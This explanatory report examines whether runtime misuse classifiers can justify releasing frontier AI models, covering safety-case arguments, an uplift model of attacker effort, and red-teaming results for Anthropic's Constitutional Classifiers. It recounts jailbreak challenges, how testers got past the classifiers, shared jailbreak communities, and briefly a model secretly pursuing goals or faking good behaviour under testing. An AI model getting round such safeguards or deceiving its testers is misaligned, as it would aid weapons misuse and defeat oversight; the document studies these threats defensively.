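# Can runtime classifiers justify releasing a frontier AI model? The safety-case argument and what outside testers found

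## What classifiers do and what a safety case must show

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Some may now be able to give real help to a person who wants to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Their developers still want to offer them to the public because the same abilities help scientists and people who defend networks. Several developers therefore use runtime classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity during use and can block a response. To justify a release with these classifiers, the developer has to grant that the model is dangerous and that some people will try to misuse it, and then show with evidence that the classifiers will stop enough of those people.

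*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that Meta made by retraining a small language model on examples its staff had labelled safe or unsafe. It classifies the user's prompt and the model's response separately. Its output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to that word serves as a score. Llama Guard covered broad categories such as hate speech and criminal planning. The classifiers that developers now rely on in release decisions cover a much narrower range of material, and people work for days to get around them.

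### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks for help with one step in producing a biological weapon. An input classifier scores the request before the model answers it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose input classifier immediately rejects harmful requests and logs each incident.

A request that gets through reaches the model itself, which the developer has trained to decline such requests. That training is a weak barrier on its own, so developers put separate systems around the model. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that the training changes a model only superficially. They also doubt that any training can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get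 past a model's safeguards).

If the model starts to answer, an output classifier checks the answer as it appears. A January 2025 paper by Anthropic, quoted by the AI blogger Simon Willison, describes a classifier that reassesses the whole answer at every token (a word or piece of a word), so it can stop the answer partway through. The user may then see a refusal, or the conversation may end. Some developers use a fallback instead. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the request goes to an older, less capable model.

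Checking continues after the conversation ends. Offline monitoring can use larger and slower classifiers because no user is waiting for a reply. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives this as the reason offline monitors perform better than live ones, though they cannot intervene at the moment of misuse. Developers use what these monitors find to act against accounts. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer suspends a user who keeps sending suspicious requests, then warns and finally bans them. A staff member reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities, and identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name.

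Shah and colleagues recommend combining low-compute probes that read the model's internal activity, purpose-built classifiers, general language models instructed to look for misuse, and human reviewers. They argue that these fail in "somewhat decorrelated" ways. How much a second layer adds depends on how independent its failures are from the first layer's. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if the same attacks fool both. A developer who multiplies miss rates together is assuming independence, and skilled attackers look for inputs on which the layers fail together.

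### The threshold

A classifier typically produces a score, and the system blocks a request when the score passes a threshold that the developer sets. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Some harmless requests look like harmful ones, so no threshold can eliminate both missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones, and only a better classifier can reduce both at once.

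Harmful requests are also rare, so catching a few more of them can mean blocking many more harmless ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. At a low threshold, the classifier might catch 95 of the harmful requests and block 1% of the harmless ones, causing about 10,000 false refusals (harmless requests that the system blocks). At a higher threshold, it might catch 80 of the harmful requests and block only 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. The developer has to decide whether blocking 15 more harmful requests a day is worth 9,000 more false refusals. The answer may well be yes if the requests are for help with a weapon, but it is much less obvious if they are for help with ordinary computer bugs.

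Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this choice as a safety margin. The company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. For Fable 5 it made this margin wider than in any earlier launch, accepting that more legitimate users would have requests blocked. Anthropic has since adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier in the other direction, so that it blocks far fewer harmless questions.

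The margin also helps against jailbreaks. An attacker who makes it only slightly past the classifier gets answers to requests that were harmless anyway, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. The idea is sensible, and it means a count of jailbreaks is not very informative unless we know what the attacker obtained in each. But the developer decides which requests belong to the margin and which to the harmful core, so it has a large say in whether a bypass counts as minor.

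### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets a model to comply with most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, while a narrow jailbreak unlocks little beyond one behaviour.

Testers define "universal" differently. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) focuses mainly on techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. Clymer and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a procedure that anyone can apply to any question to get the same answer as unrestricted access would give. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of a newer classifier design, requires highly detailed answers to all of the target questions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes techniques that override safeguards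 across a range of harmful request categories. A finding of "no universal jailbreak" is less reassuring when the standard is every question, since a technique that answered nine questions in ten would not have counted.

The argument for worrying most about universal jailbreaks depends on how an attacker would use the model. In its safeguards report, Anthropic expects that people without expert training who try to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The processes involved often fail and often have bottleneck steps, so an attacker who gets help with only some stages may end up with nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project raises 40 questions, and that each narrow jailbreak takes five hours to find and gets an answer to one of them. The attacker would spend 200 hours finding jailbreaks. A universal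 jailbreak takes one long search, and if the finder publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort.

Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses in focusing on universal jailbreaks. In its safeguards report, the company concedes that a novice might extract a good plan in a short time and then carry it out without the model. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis because it thought them less likely, though it could not rule them out. The second weakness concerns cyberattacks, since one unknown flaw in widely used software can be serious by itself. Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity, published in July 2026, accounts for this by letting a single dangerous output raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique. The focus on universal jailbreaks developed around weapons that take many steps to make, so it applies to cyberattacks only when they are also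 long projects.

### Two ways to argue that a release is safe

Engineers in other fields argue that a system is safe by writing a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early proposal to apply the form to advanced AI, reports that six industries in the UK use it. Shah and colleagues take their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that must make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Because the environment is part of the argument, a case for a model that the public reaches through the developer's servers does not carry over to the same model deployed elsewhere. A safety case does not have to show zero risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral centre for safe AI, uses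 the phrase "acceptably safe".

The simplest safety case for an AI model is based on inability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches it as the claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer identifies the abilities that the harm would require, finds test tasks that stand in for them, and shows that the model does badly on those tasks. Google DeepMind made this kind of case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, addressing the danger that the model might secretly pursue its own goals. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the argument, the model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, so showing that it lacks either one is enough.

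Inability arguments are attractive because they don't require guessing how clever or patient attackers will be. Critics can still object that the testers did not try hard enough. Shah and colleagues mention an experiment in which better tools and prompting raised a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, with no change to the model. As models improve, developers also lose the argument once tests can no longer rule out danger, even if they don't prove it. Anthropic was in that position with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

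The remaining argument is that the model can do the harmful thing, but the developer's safeguards will stop the people who ask for it. The evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Shah and colleagues call it naive to infer that outsiders cannot extract anything dangerous just because the developer's own testers cannot, since outsiders may try much harder. To compensate, they suggest giving the testers advantages that real attackers would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences or deliberately loosened thresholds. They also suggest keeping the testers separate from the team that built the safeguards, so that the two do not share blind spots. Even then, they concede, red-teaming measures how hard it is to reach the dangerous ability, and nobody yet has a good way to turn that difficulty into an overall level of risk.

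### The four claims

Clymer and colleagues' worked example uses calculations, while Anthropic's 2025 documents rely mostly on verbal argument, but both depend on the same four claims: that the safeguards cover the threats that matter, that bypassing them takes more effort than attackers will make, that the developer notices when the safeguards fail, and that they are repaired before harm occurs.

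Coverage depends on expert judgement about which routes to harm are realistic. Anthropic interprets its own standard as requiring it to find the most likely routes and put significant obstacles in them, not to block every route. The classifiers it launched with Claude Opus 4 initially covered only biological weapons. The argument by Clymer and colleagues requires experts to agree that one route accounts for the danger and that the test questions represent it fairly. They expect this to be hard in fields with many routes to harm.

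Red-teaming can estimate how many hours skilled people need to evade the classifiers. It can't measure how many hours or how much money a would-be attacker would spend, so Clymer and colleagues use informed guesses in their quantitative model. The safety case must also consider whichever route available to anyone takes the least time or money. Their hypothetical developer therefore buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay.

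No developer in this debate promises that its safeguards will hold forever. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that perfect resistance is probably not possible for any company at present and that universal jailbreaks are likely to be found eventually. The safety case therefore also needs to cover detection. Anthropic relies on offline monitoring, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets. With Fable 5, it also began requiring that customers' data be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate. These measures could still miss an attacker who tells nobody and whose requests look as innocent to the offline monitor as they did to the live classifier. Anthropic's 2025 plan included a partial check for this problem, which was to run the monitors on the traffic of its paid jailbreak hunters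 and count how many of the hunters were flagged.

Speed of repair is the easiest claim to quantify. Anthropic estimates in its safeguards report that it can often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness exposed by an attack may take weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues allow one month, with restricting access to the model as the last resort. Their month starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, so the full time from a jailbreak's first use to its patch also includes however long the developer took to notice.

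A month is fast enough only if the attacker needs longer than that. Clymer and colleagues say it would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Their argument assumes that an attacker needs a long project with many questions. This assumption makes universal jailbreaks the main thing to prevent, and it gives the developer time to recover when prevention fails. If the assumption is wrong for some threat, the safety case can't rely on either point.

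### Public or stolen weights

All of this assumes that people use the model through the developer's own service. Runtime classifiers give no protection once a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are public or stolen, because the classifiers are separate programs and anyone with the weights can run the model without them. The model's own refusals then give little protection either, because further training easily removes them, as Shah and colleagues point out. Clymer and colleagues set openly released models aside for this reason, and suggest that developers of such models would need another kind of argument, such as that society has become better able to withstand misuse.

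When a model stays on the developer's servers, the argument from safeguards also depends on nobody having copied the weights. In 2025, Anthropic introduced security measures alongside its classifiers, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a requirement that two people approve sensitive actions. It designed these measures to protect against non-state attackers.

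## A worked safety case for misuse safeguards

Clymer and colleagues published their example safety case in May 2025 to show how a developer can use red-teaming results to decide whether to release a model. A developer that learns its classifiers add 40 hours to an attacker's work still has to decide whether that is enough. The example uses such a figure to estimate expected harm, which the developer compares with a limit it has set beforehand.

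The AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped write the example, had issued more general guidance three months earlier. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retesting, and judges whether all of this is sufficient. AISI wants third parties to collect or check the evidence. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template that helps developers apply the steps.

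The five steps do not specify what to measure or what result is good enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as one possible way to decide both. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, reports in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

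### The argument in order

The top claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of some class of large-scale harm above a threshold. The developer expresses the threshold as a quantity, such as expected deaths per year, so it must first convert labels like "high risk" into numbers. Because the model would give attackers meaningful help without safeguards, the developer can't use an inability argument like the one in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024).

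The first supporting claim is that the model can push risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. A novice here means someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The evidence is the opinion of experts who have seen capability test results. Clymer and colleagues present the case as suitable for any domain, but their evidence mentions novices developing pathogens, so they evidently had biological weapons in mind. If the model also gives dangerous help to trained scientists or well-funded groups, the rest of the argument doesn't cover that risk.

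The second claim is that the risk from this one route stays below the threshold as long as the developer keeps its safeguards and follows its procedures. The developer promises to fix any problem within a month of spotting it. It also estimates how high the risk could rise over the next month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. If that estimate is below the threshold, a month is enough time to respond.

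The argument holds only if the tests do not overstate how well the safeguards work. The developer gives four reasons to think they don't: experts vouch that the test requests are representative, the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use, the testers are more capable than novices, and the model behaves the same way in tests as it does with customers. On the last point, Clymer and colleagues argue that the language models of early 2025 did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer would need fresh evidence for each new model.

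The third claim is that the safeguards will stay in place. The developer points to its own commitments and adds that no outsider seems both willing and able to remove them. This support is weak because false refusals annoy paying customers, which gives the developer a motive to loosen the classifiers, and only its own promises prevent it from doing so.

### Measuring the effort of evasion

Experts on the chosen route to harm first write a set of harmful requests that covers the route's stages. If a request is too dangerous to show to testers, the experts substitute a milder one, and the developer has to show that its safeguards treat both alike. The people who build the safeguards never see the set, so they can't tune the classifiers to it.

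Testers then try to obtain the answers, using any wording and in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model's answer). Each tester's results form a curve relating the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

Account bans would disrupt this test, so the developer measures them separately. When the system would have banned a tester, it notifies the tester and adds time to their score. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

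The test also needs an adjusted patching schedule. The hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks, but a tester who found a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next update. Experts in the example judge that a real novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day, because other work takes up the rest of the day. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

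Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond what the testers reached. Clymer and colleagues think this extrapolation is hard to do well, which is one reason they recommend testing continuously.

### The uplift model

The uplift model estimates harm from the effort needed to evade the safeguards. Its main idea is that attackers have limited patience. Safeguards make a project take longer, so some people who would otherwise have finished it give up.

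The model has seven inputs. Clymer and colleagues list their parameter settings on a companion website rather than in the paper, so the values in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Expert judgement | 64 |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement | 1,000 deaths |
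| f_T(t) | How long novices are willing to keep trying | Expert judgement | 32 remain after 10 weeks, 16 after 20, and so on |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Expert judgement | 1% after 60 weeks of work, zero before |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unrestricted assistant | Expert judgement, using capability tests | 1% after 20 weeks of work, zero before |
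| Q | Harmful requests per unit of time with the unrestricted assistant | Expert judgement, using capability tests | 4 per week |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade safeguards for r requests | Red-teaming | 10 hours per request |

The uplift is the difference between the risk with the safeguarded assistant and the risk with no assistant:

U(A_post) = R(A_post) − R(A_none)

Each risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success. The average runs over how long different people persist:

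R(A_none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R(A_post) = aD ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

(The paper prints p_pre in the first of these two equations. By its own definitions the term should be p_none, since the equation describes a world without the assistant.)

The remaining unknown is p_post, the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant. The model derives it from the unrestricted case:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

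A novice sending requests to an unrestricted assistant at a rate of Q takes r/Q to make r requests. With safeguards, the novice takes r/Q + E(r), where E(r) is the extra time needed to evade them.

With the invented numbers, only one novice in 64 lasts the 60 weeks that the project takes without the assistant. That person has a 1% chance of success, so the expected toll is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 deaths a year. The unrestricted assistant shortens the project to 20 weeks. Sixteen people last that long, so the expected toll rises to 160 deaths a year.

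With the safeguards in place, someone making four requests a week for 20 weeks has to evade them 80 times. At 10 hours per request, evasion adds 800 hours, or another 20 weeks of full-time work. The project now takes 40 weeks, and twelve of the sixteen people who would have finished it with the unrestricted assistant give up, leaving four. The expected toll is 40 deaths a year, so the uplift is 30. If the developer has set its threshold at an uplift of 50, it can release the model.

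The conclusion changes quickly with evasion effort:

| Hours of evasion per request | Weeks to finish | People who finish | Expected deaths per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 | 160 | 150 |
| 5 | 30 | 8 | 80 | 70 |
| 10 | 40 | 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 15 | 50 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 60 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Cutting the effort from 10 hours to 5 more than doubles the uplift and puts it over the threshold. The uplift reaches the threshold at about 7 hours.

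At 20 hours per request, evasion takes 40 weeks, exactly the time the assistant would have saved. Above 20 hours, the equations give a negative uplift, because novices in the model keep making the same requests however long evasion takes. A sensible attacker would stop using the assistant, so it is better to read any negative result as zero. Clymer and colleagues say that experts may not need a quantitative model when jailbreaking clearly takes more time than it saves.

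An average can also mislead. Suppose half of the novices get past the safeguards at once and the other half need 20 hours per request. The average is still 10 hours, but the expected toll is now 85 deaths and the uplift is 75, which is too high. Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a random variable for the whole population, so their model can account for this variation if the red team's results show how much people differ.

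### Do paid testers resemble real attackers?

Red-teaming supplies only one of the seven inputs, and it relies on paid testers to stand in for people who want to cause mass harm. The testers might be less motivated, can't break the law to get accounts, and might prefer not to find anything if they work for the developer or own its shares.

Clymer and colleagues try to make the testers more capable than the attackers they represent. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, drops those who do much worse than their colleagues, and makes sure none hold equity in the company. It also runs a public competition that pays only for fulfilled requests. Testers may start with the easiest requests, while a novice has to take them in the order the project demands. Testers may also submit an answer every five minutes and learn its score, whereas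 a novice who receives a plausible but wrong answer may discover the error only after weeks of work. The developer falls back on expert judgement to adjust the result for illegal methods.

These advantages make it believable that the average tester outperforms the average novice, but they compensate less for the difference in numbers. A red team has perhaps a few dozen members, while a released model has millions of users, some of whom will be lucky or unusually inventive. If 2% of users could evade the safeguards with no effort, a team of 30 drawn at random from those millions would include none of them slightly more than half the time.

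In the worked example, missing that 2% would add only two to three expected deaths a year if those people kept the method to themselves. Missing them would matter far more if one of them shared the method with everyone else.

### One jailbreak, many users

The uplift model treats novices' attempts as independent, so it assumes each novice must spend the full time needed to evade the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, though they say all can be made conservative. The independence assumption fails most clearly when someone publishes a jailbreak. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 400 hours to find. If each novice had to find it alone, each would lose 10 weeks and the uplift would be 70. If one person finds it and posts it online, nobody else loses any time, and the uplift rises to 150.

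People share jailbreaks. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites earlier research that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. That count covers jailbreaks of every kind, so it gives little indication of how many would defeat classifiers built to stop weapons development. In related work on ordinary cybercrime, *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) starts from the large fixed effort needed to develop a way to exploit a software flaw. Its theory predicts that people who attack at scale will put off developing new methods and use only one flaw per version of a program. Such attackers respond to the effort required, as the uplift model assumes, but they would also have good reason to use a jailbreak that someone else had already developed.

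Clymer and colleagues have two main replies. The red team may use whatever novices can get, including jailbreaks found online or bought on black markets with a novice's budget, so a published jailbreak shows up as a sudden fall in E(r) when the developer re-estimates risk after release. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks.

This deals reasonably well with jailbreaks that anyone can find. Rewards for reporting are less dependable because many people who find jailbreaks may have no access to them. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks, and their programmes covering weapons require researchers to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The hypothetical developer's 24-hour patching is also optimistic compared with Anthropic's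 estimates for its own fixes.

The red team would miss a jailbreak that circulates privately, but such a jailbreak would also help fewer people. In the worked example, the uplift stays under the threshold until about one novice in six has the jailbreak. This assumes novices who have it are no more persistent than the rest. They may well be more persistent, since determined people look harder for jailbreaks.

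The second reply concerns time. Clymer and colleagues simulate many attempts by novices, starting on random dates, and then assume the safeguards fail completely on a chosen day. From that day, each novice continues from the progress already made, but at the speed of someone with unrestricted access. In their example, risk crosses the threshold three months after the failure, so the developer's one-month limit leaves time to spare.

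The delay exists because the projects are long. With the invented numbers above, a novice who starts on the day of the collapse still needs 20 weeks. Someone 30 weeks into a 40-week project would need only 5 more weeks instead of 10, so the first extra successes could come sooner. The three-month delay therefore depends on the chosen parameters and would be shorter for any quicker route to harm. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start. Wide publicity could easily draw in people who would otherwise never have tried.

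### Whether harm estimates can bear the load

The estimated uplift is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage per successful attack, and red-teaming measures neither. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people instead of 1,000, the uplift in the worked example rises from 30 to 300 with no change in the classifiers.

In cybersecurity there is at least some data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation, multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success. It starts from a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which the paper treats as a lower bound. But the figures for how much safeguards and access rules reduce harm are the paper's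 own placeholders, and it recommends replacing them with results from independent audits, including audits of jailbreak success.

They argue that none of the three quantities can be observed for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can check the model's predictions against outcomes. They decline to give numbers for attack frequency or harm. This is a problem for the example safety case, because its other assumptions, such as long projects with many requests, fit biology best.

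Asking experts does not remove the difficulty. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Their answers varied much more on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the impact (which correspond to a and D in the uplift model) than on other factors. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, another GovAI study, includes a pilot survey on what would happen if AI let many more people write elite attack code. The median estimate of total annual damage from worms rose two- to fivefold. Answers like these can show that a danger deserves attention, but they are a weak basis for a release decision if the case passes at one end of the range and fails at the other.

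The estimate of damage per attack matters less when safeguards are very strong. In the worked example, raising that damage tenfold increases the evasion effort the safeguards must require from about 7 hours per request to about 17. At 20 hours, the assistant saves an attacker no time, so the uplift is zero however deadly an attack would be. A developer with very strong safeguards can therefore avoid most of the argument about harm, but it still has to know how much time the unrestricted assistant saves, which is also partly guesswork. Anterola and colleagues point out that existing tests concentrate on the early, informational stages of a biological attack, and that there are no agreed tests of what AI contributes to the later, hands-on stages.

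The baseline is another problem, because uplift is measured against the risk that would exist without this assistant, and that risk depends on what other companies offer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, warns that attackers who are stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model that helps them. If a rival already sold an equally capable assistant without effective safeguards, novices in the worked example could finish in 20 weeks anyway. The baseline would then be 160 deaths, and the developer could claim that its own model added nothing. That might be true of one release, but every developer could make the same claim while the total risk stayed high.

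Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than having no model. They advise caution wherever the result is sensitive to the model's details. They recommend choosing pessimistic values, but warn that too much pessimism would "cry wolf" and burden developers for no reason. In the worked example, a developer that assumed 10,000 deaths per attack as its pessimistic value would have to withhold a model that it could release if it assumed 1,000.

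## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: robustness, refusals and compute

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues needs an estimate of the effort it takes to get past the safeguards, which red-teaming can supply. Anthropic has published figures of this kind for its Constitutional Classifiers, the runtime classifiers it developed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It has also published how much extra computing power the classifiers use and how much they increase refusals. These figures describe several systems, so it takes some care to tell which ones belong together.

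### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that Willison quotes, describes the original method, which starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or delivering tightly controlled chemical agents. It permits, among other things, the chemistry of cooking and batteries and school laboratory procedures. It also permits fake IDs and phishing scams, because the classifiers are meant only to recognise chemical weapons, and other harmful requests are left to the model's own training.

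A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. To vary the examples, the researchers use software to translate them, rephrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless requests from contractors.

The researchers retrain two language models on this collection. The input classifier judges whether a request is harmful by predicting the next words of a fixed sentence about it. The output classifier predicts from the part of an answer written so far whether the full answer will be harmful. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the output classifier stopped about 1% of them only after the harmful part had come through.

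Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained without examples generated from the permitted half of the list caught far fewer jailbreaks at the same rate of false refusals. Those examples probably teach a classifier to tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry. The written list also makes the classifiers easier to update, because when a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

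### The prototype

Anthropic built its first test system by retraining Claude 3.5 Sonnet into classifiers and placing them around the same model. It invited 405 people to attack the system through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, and 183 of them actively took part over two months. Anthropic told them how the system worked and offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons.

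A grading model compared each answer with an unrestricted model's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well on a checklist of relevant details. None of the participants' 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant passed on six across all their reports combined. Sharma and colleagues think the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, in which case these counts somewhat understate how well the classifiers did.

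The paper's "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious figure from the low end of an estimate. The researchers counted the periods in which each participant was active and calibrated the total against a survey of participants. Their mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make all of these figures too high.

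One report did appear to answer every question, because a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers did not count this as a jailbreak, which is fair in a study of classifiers. A developer deciding whether to release a model would have to count it, because an attacker gets the same text whichever component fails.

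The prototype's much bigger problem was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it unsellable. The 3,000 hours of testing show that very strict classifiers can hold out against a large group of paid testers, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the same result from classifiers that customers will tolerate.

Sharma and colleagues also sketch what their results could mean for a real weapons project, using a hypothetical one with 50 steps that must all succeed. With an unrestricted model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the classifiers, they assume the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed answer the other 40%. A half-detailed answer gives a 50% chance of success, so each step succeeds 77% of the time (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5). The chance of completing all 50 steps then falls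 from about 8% to about two in a million, which the paper describes as a reduction of about five orders of magnitude.

This depends heavily on the attacker having only one try at each step. If the attacker had three independent tries at each step, the chance of finishing would be about 54% with the classifiers and 99% without them, so the classifiers would cut it by less than half. Retries are slow and expensive in a laboratory, and they don't help if the answer is wrong in the same way each time, so the true effect may lie anywhere between the one-try and three-try results. The researchers call the model illustrative and note that novices can often recover from errors by asking again.

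### A cheaper version with a different test

Anthropic then built a second system that covered only chemical weapons. Its classifiers were retrained from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. It also had a much longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. Most of the well-known 2025 figures describe this system. Its robustness figure comes from automated tests, because the 183 participants had attacked only the prototype.

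Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its ordinary safety training and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. That is a large improvement, but the test used a fixed set of prompts, whereas a human attacker can change approach after a failed attempt.

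In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. This amounted to 19 more refusals, which was not a statistically significant increase. The effect was larger in a set of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from real users, where the model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On a set of very hard chemistry questions, the false refusal rate was 26%. Sharma and colleagues think the small classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry caused these mistakes, and they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer.

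The classifiers also increased compute by 23.7%. The researchers estimated this from the average length of 1,000 real requests and answers, using Anthropic's list prices for the model and the classifiers. The figure is therefore relative to the price of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and would change if users sent longer requests or if the company guarded a cheaper model.

The researchers also applied the improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN list. This version refused about 1.74% of production traffic, well above the 0.38-point increase for chemical weapons alone. They tested it and several simpler set-ups on a sample of prompts from the bug-bounty programme. An unrestricted model gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the prototype's input classifier cut it to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.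 The improved version did better, but participants had written the prompts to beat the prototype.

In January 2025, Anthropic had a system that had withstood human attackers but refused too many requests and used too much compute to be practical. It also had a second system that reduced both problems to an acceptable level, but human attackers had not yet tried to break it.

### The public challenge

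From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. The challenge had eight questions, arranged as levels. According to Anthropic's announcement, updated after the challenge, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's technique borderline, because it needed considerable changes for some questions and had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

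Anthropic says the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it would have investigated users who kept triggering them and might have patched the weakness. Both points are reasonable, but the classifiers alone lasted only five days against a few hundred volunteers, some of whom were working for a prize that Anthropic didn't announce until the third day.

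The two participants who passed every level without a universal jailbreak are also important, because someone with a real project needs the answers and would care little whether they came from one technique or several. Anthropic's distinction between universal and other jailbreaks matters mostly if a technique spreads to other people.

### The 2026 redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, responds to weaknesses that further testing had exposed. The older design checked requests and answers separately, but some attacks could be detected only by checking both together.

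Two of the attacks that got past the classifiers also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions, from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. A safety case could give the classifiers some credit for this loss, since a less accurate model is less useful for building a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges that relying on the loss is risky, because it differed widely between the two attacks and could be much smaller with the next one.

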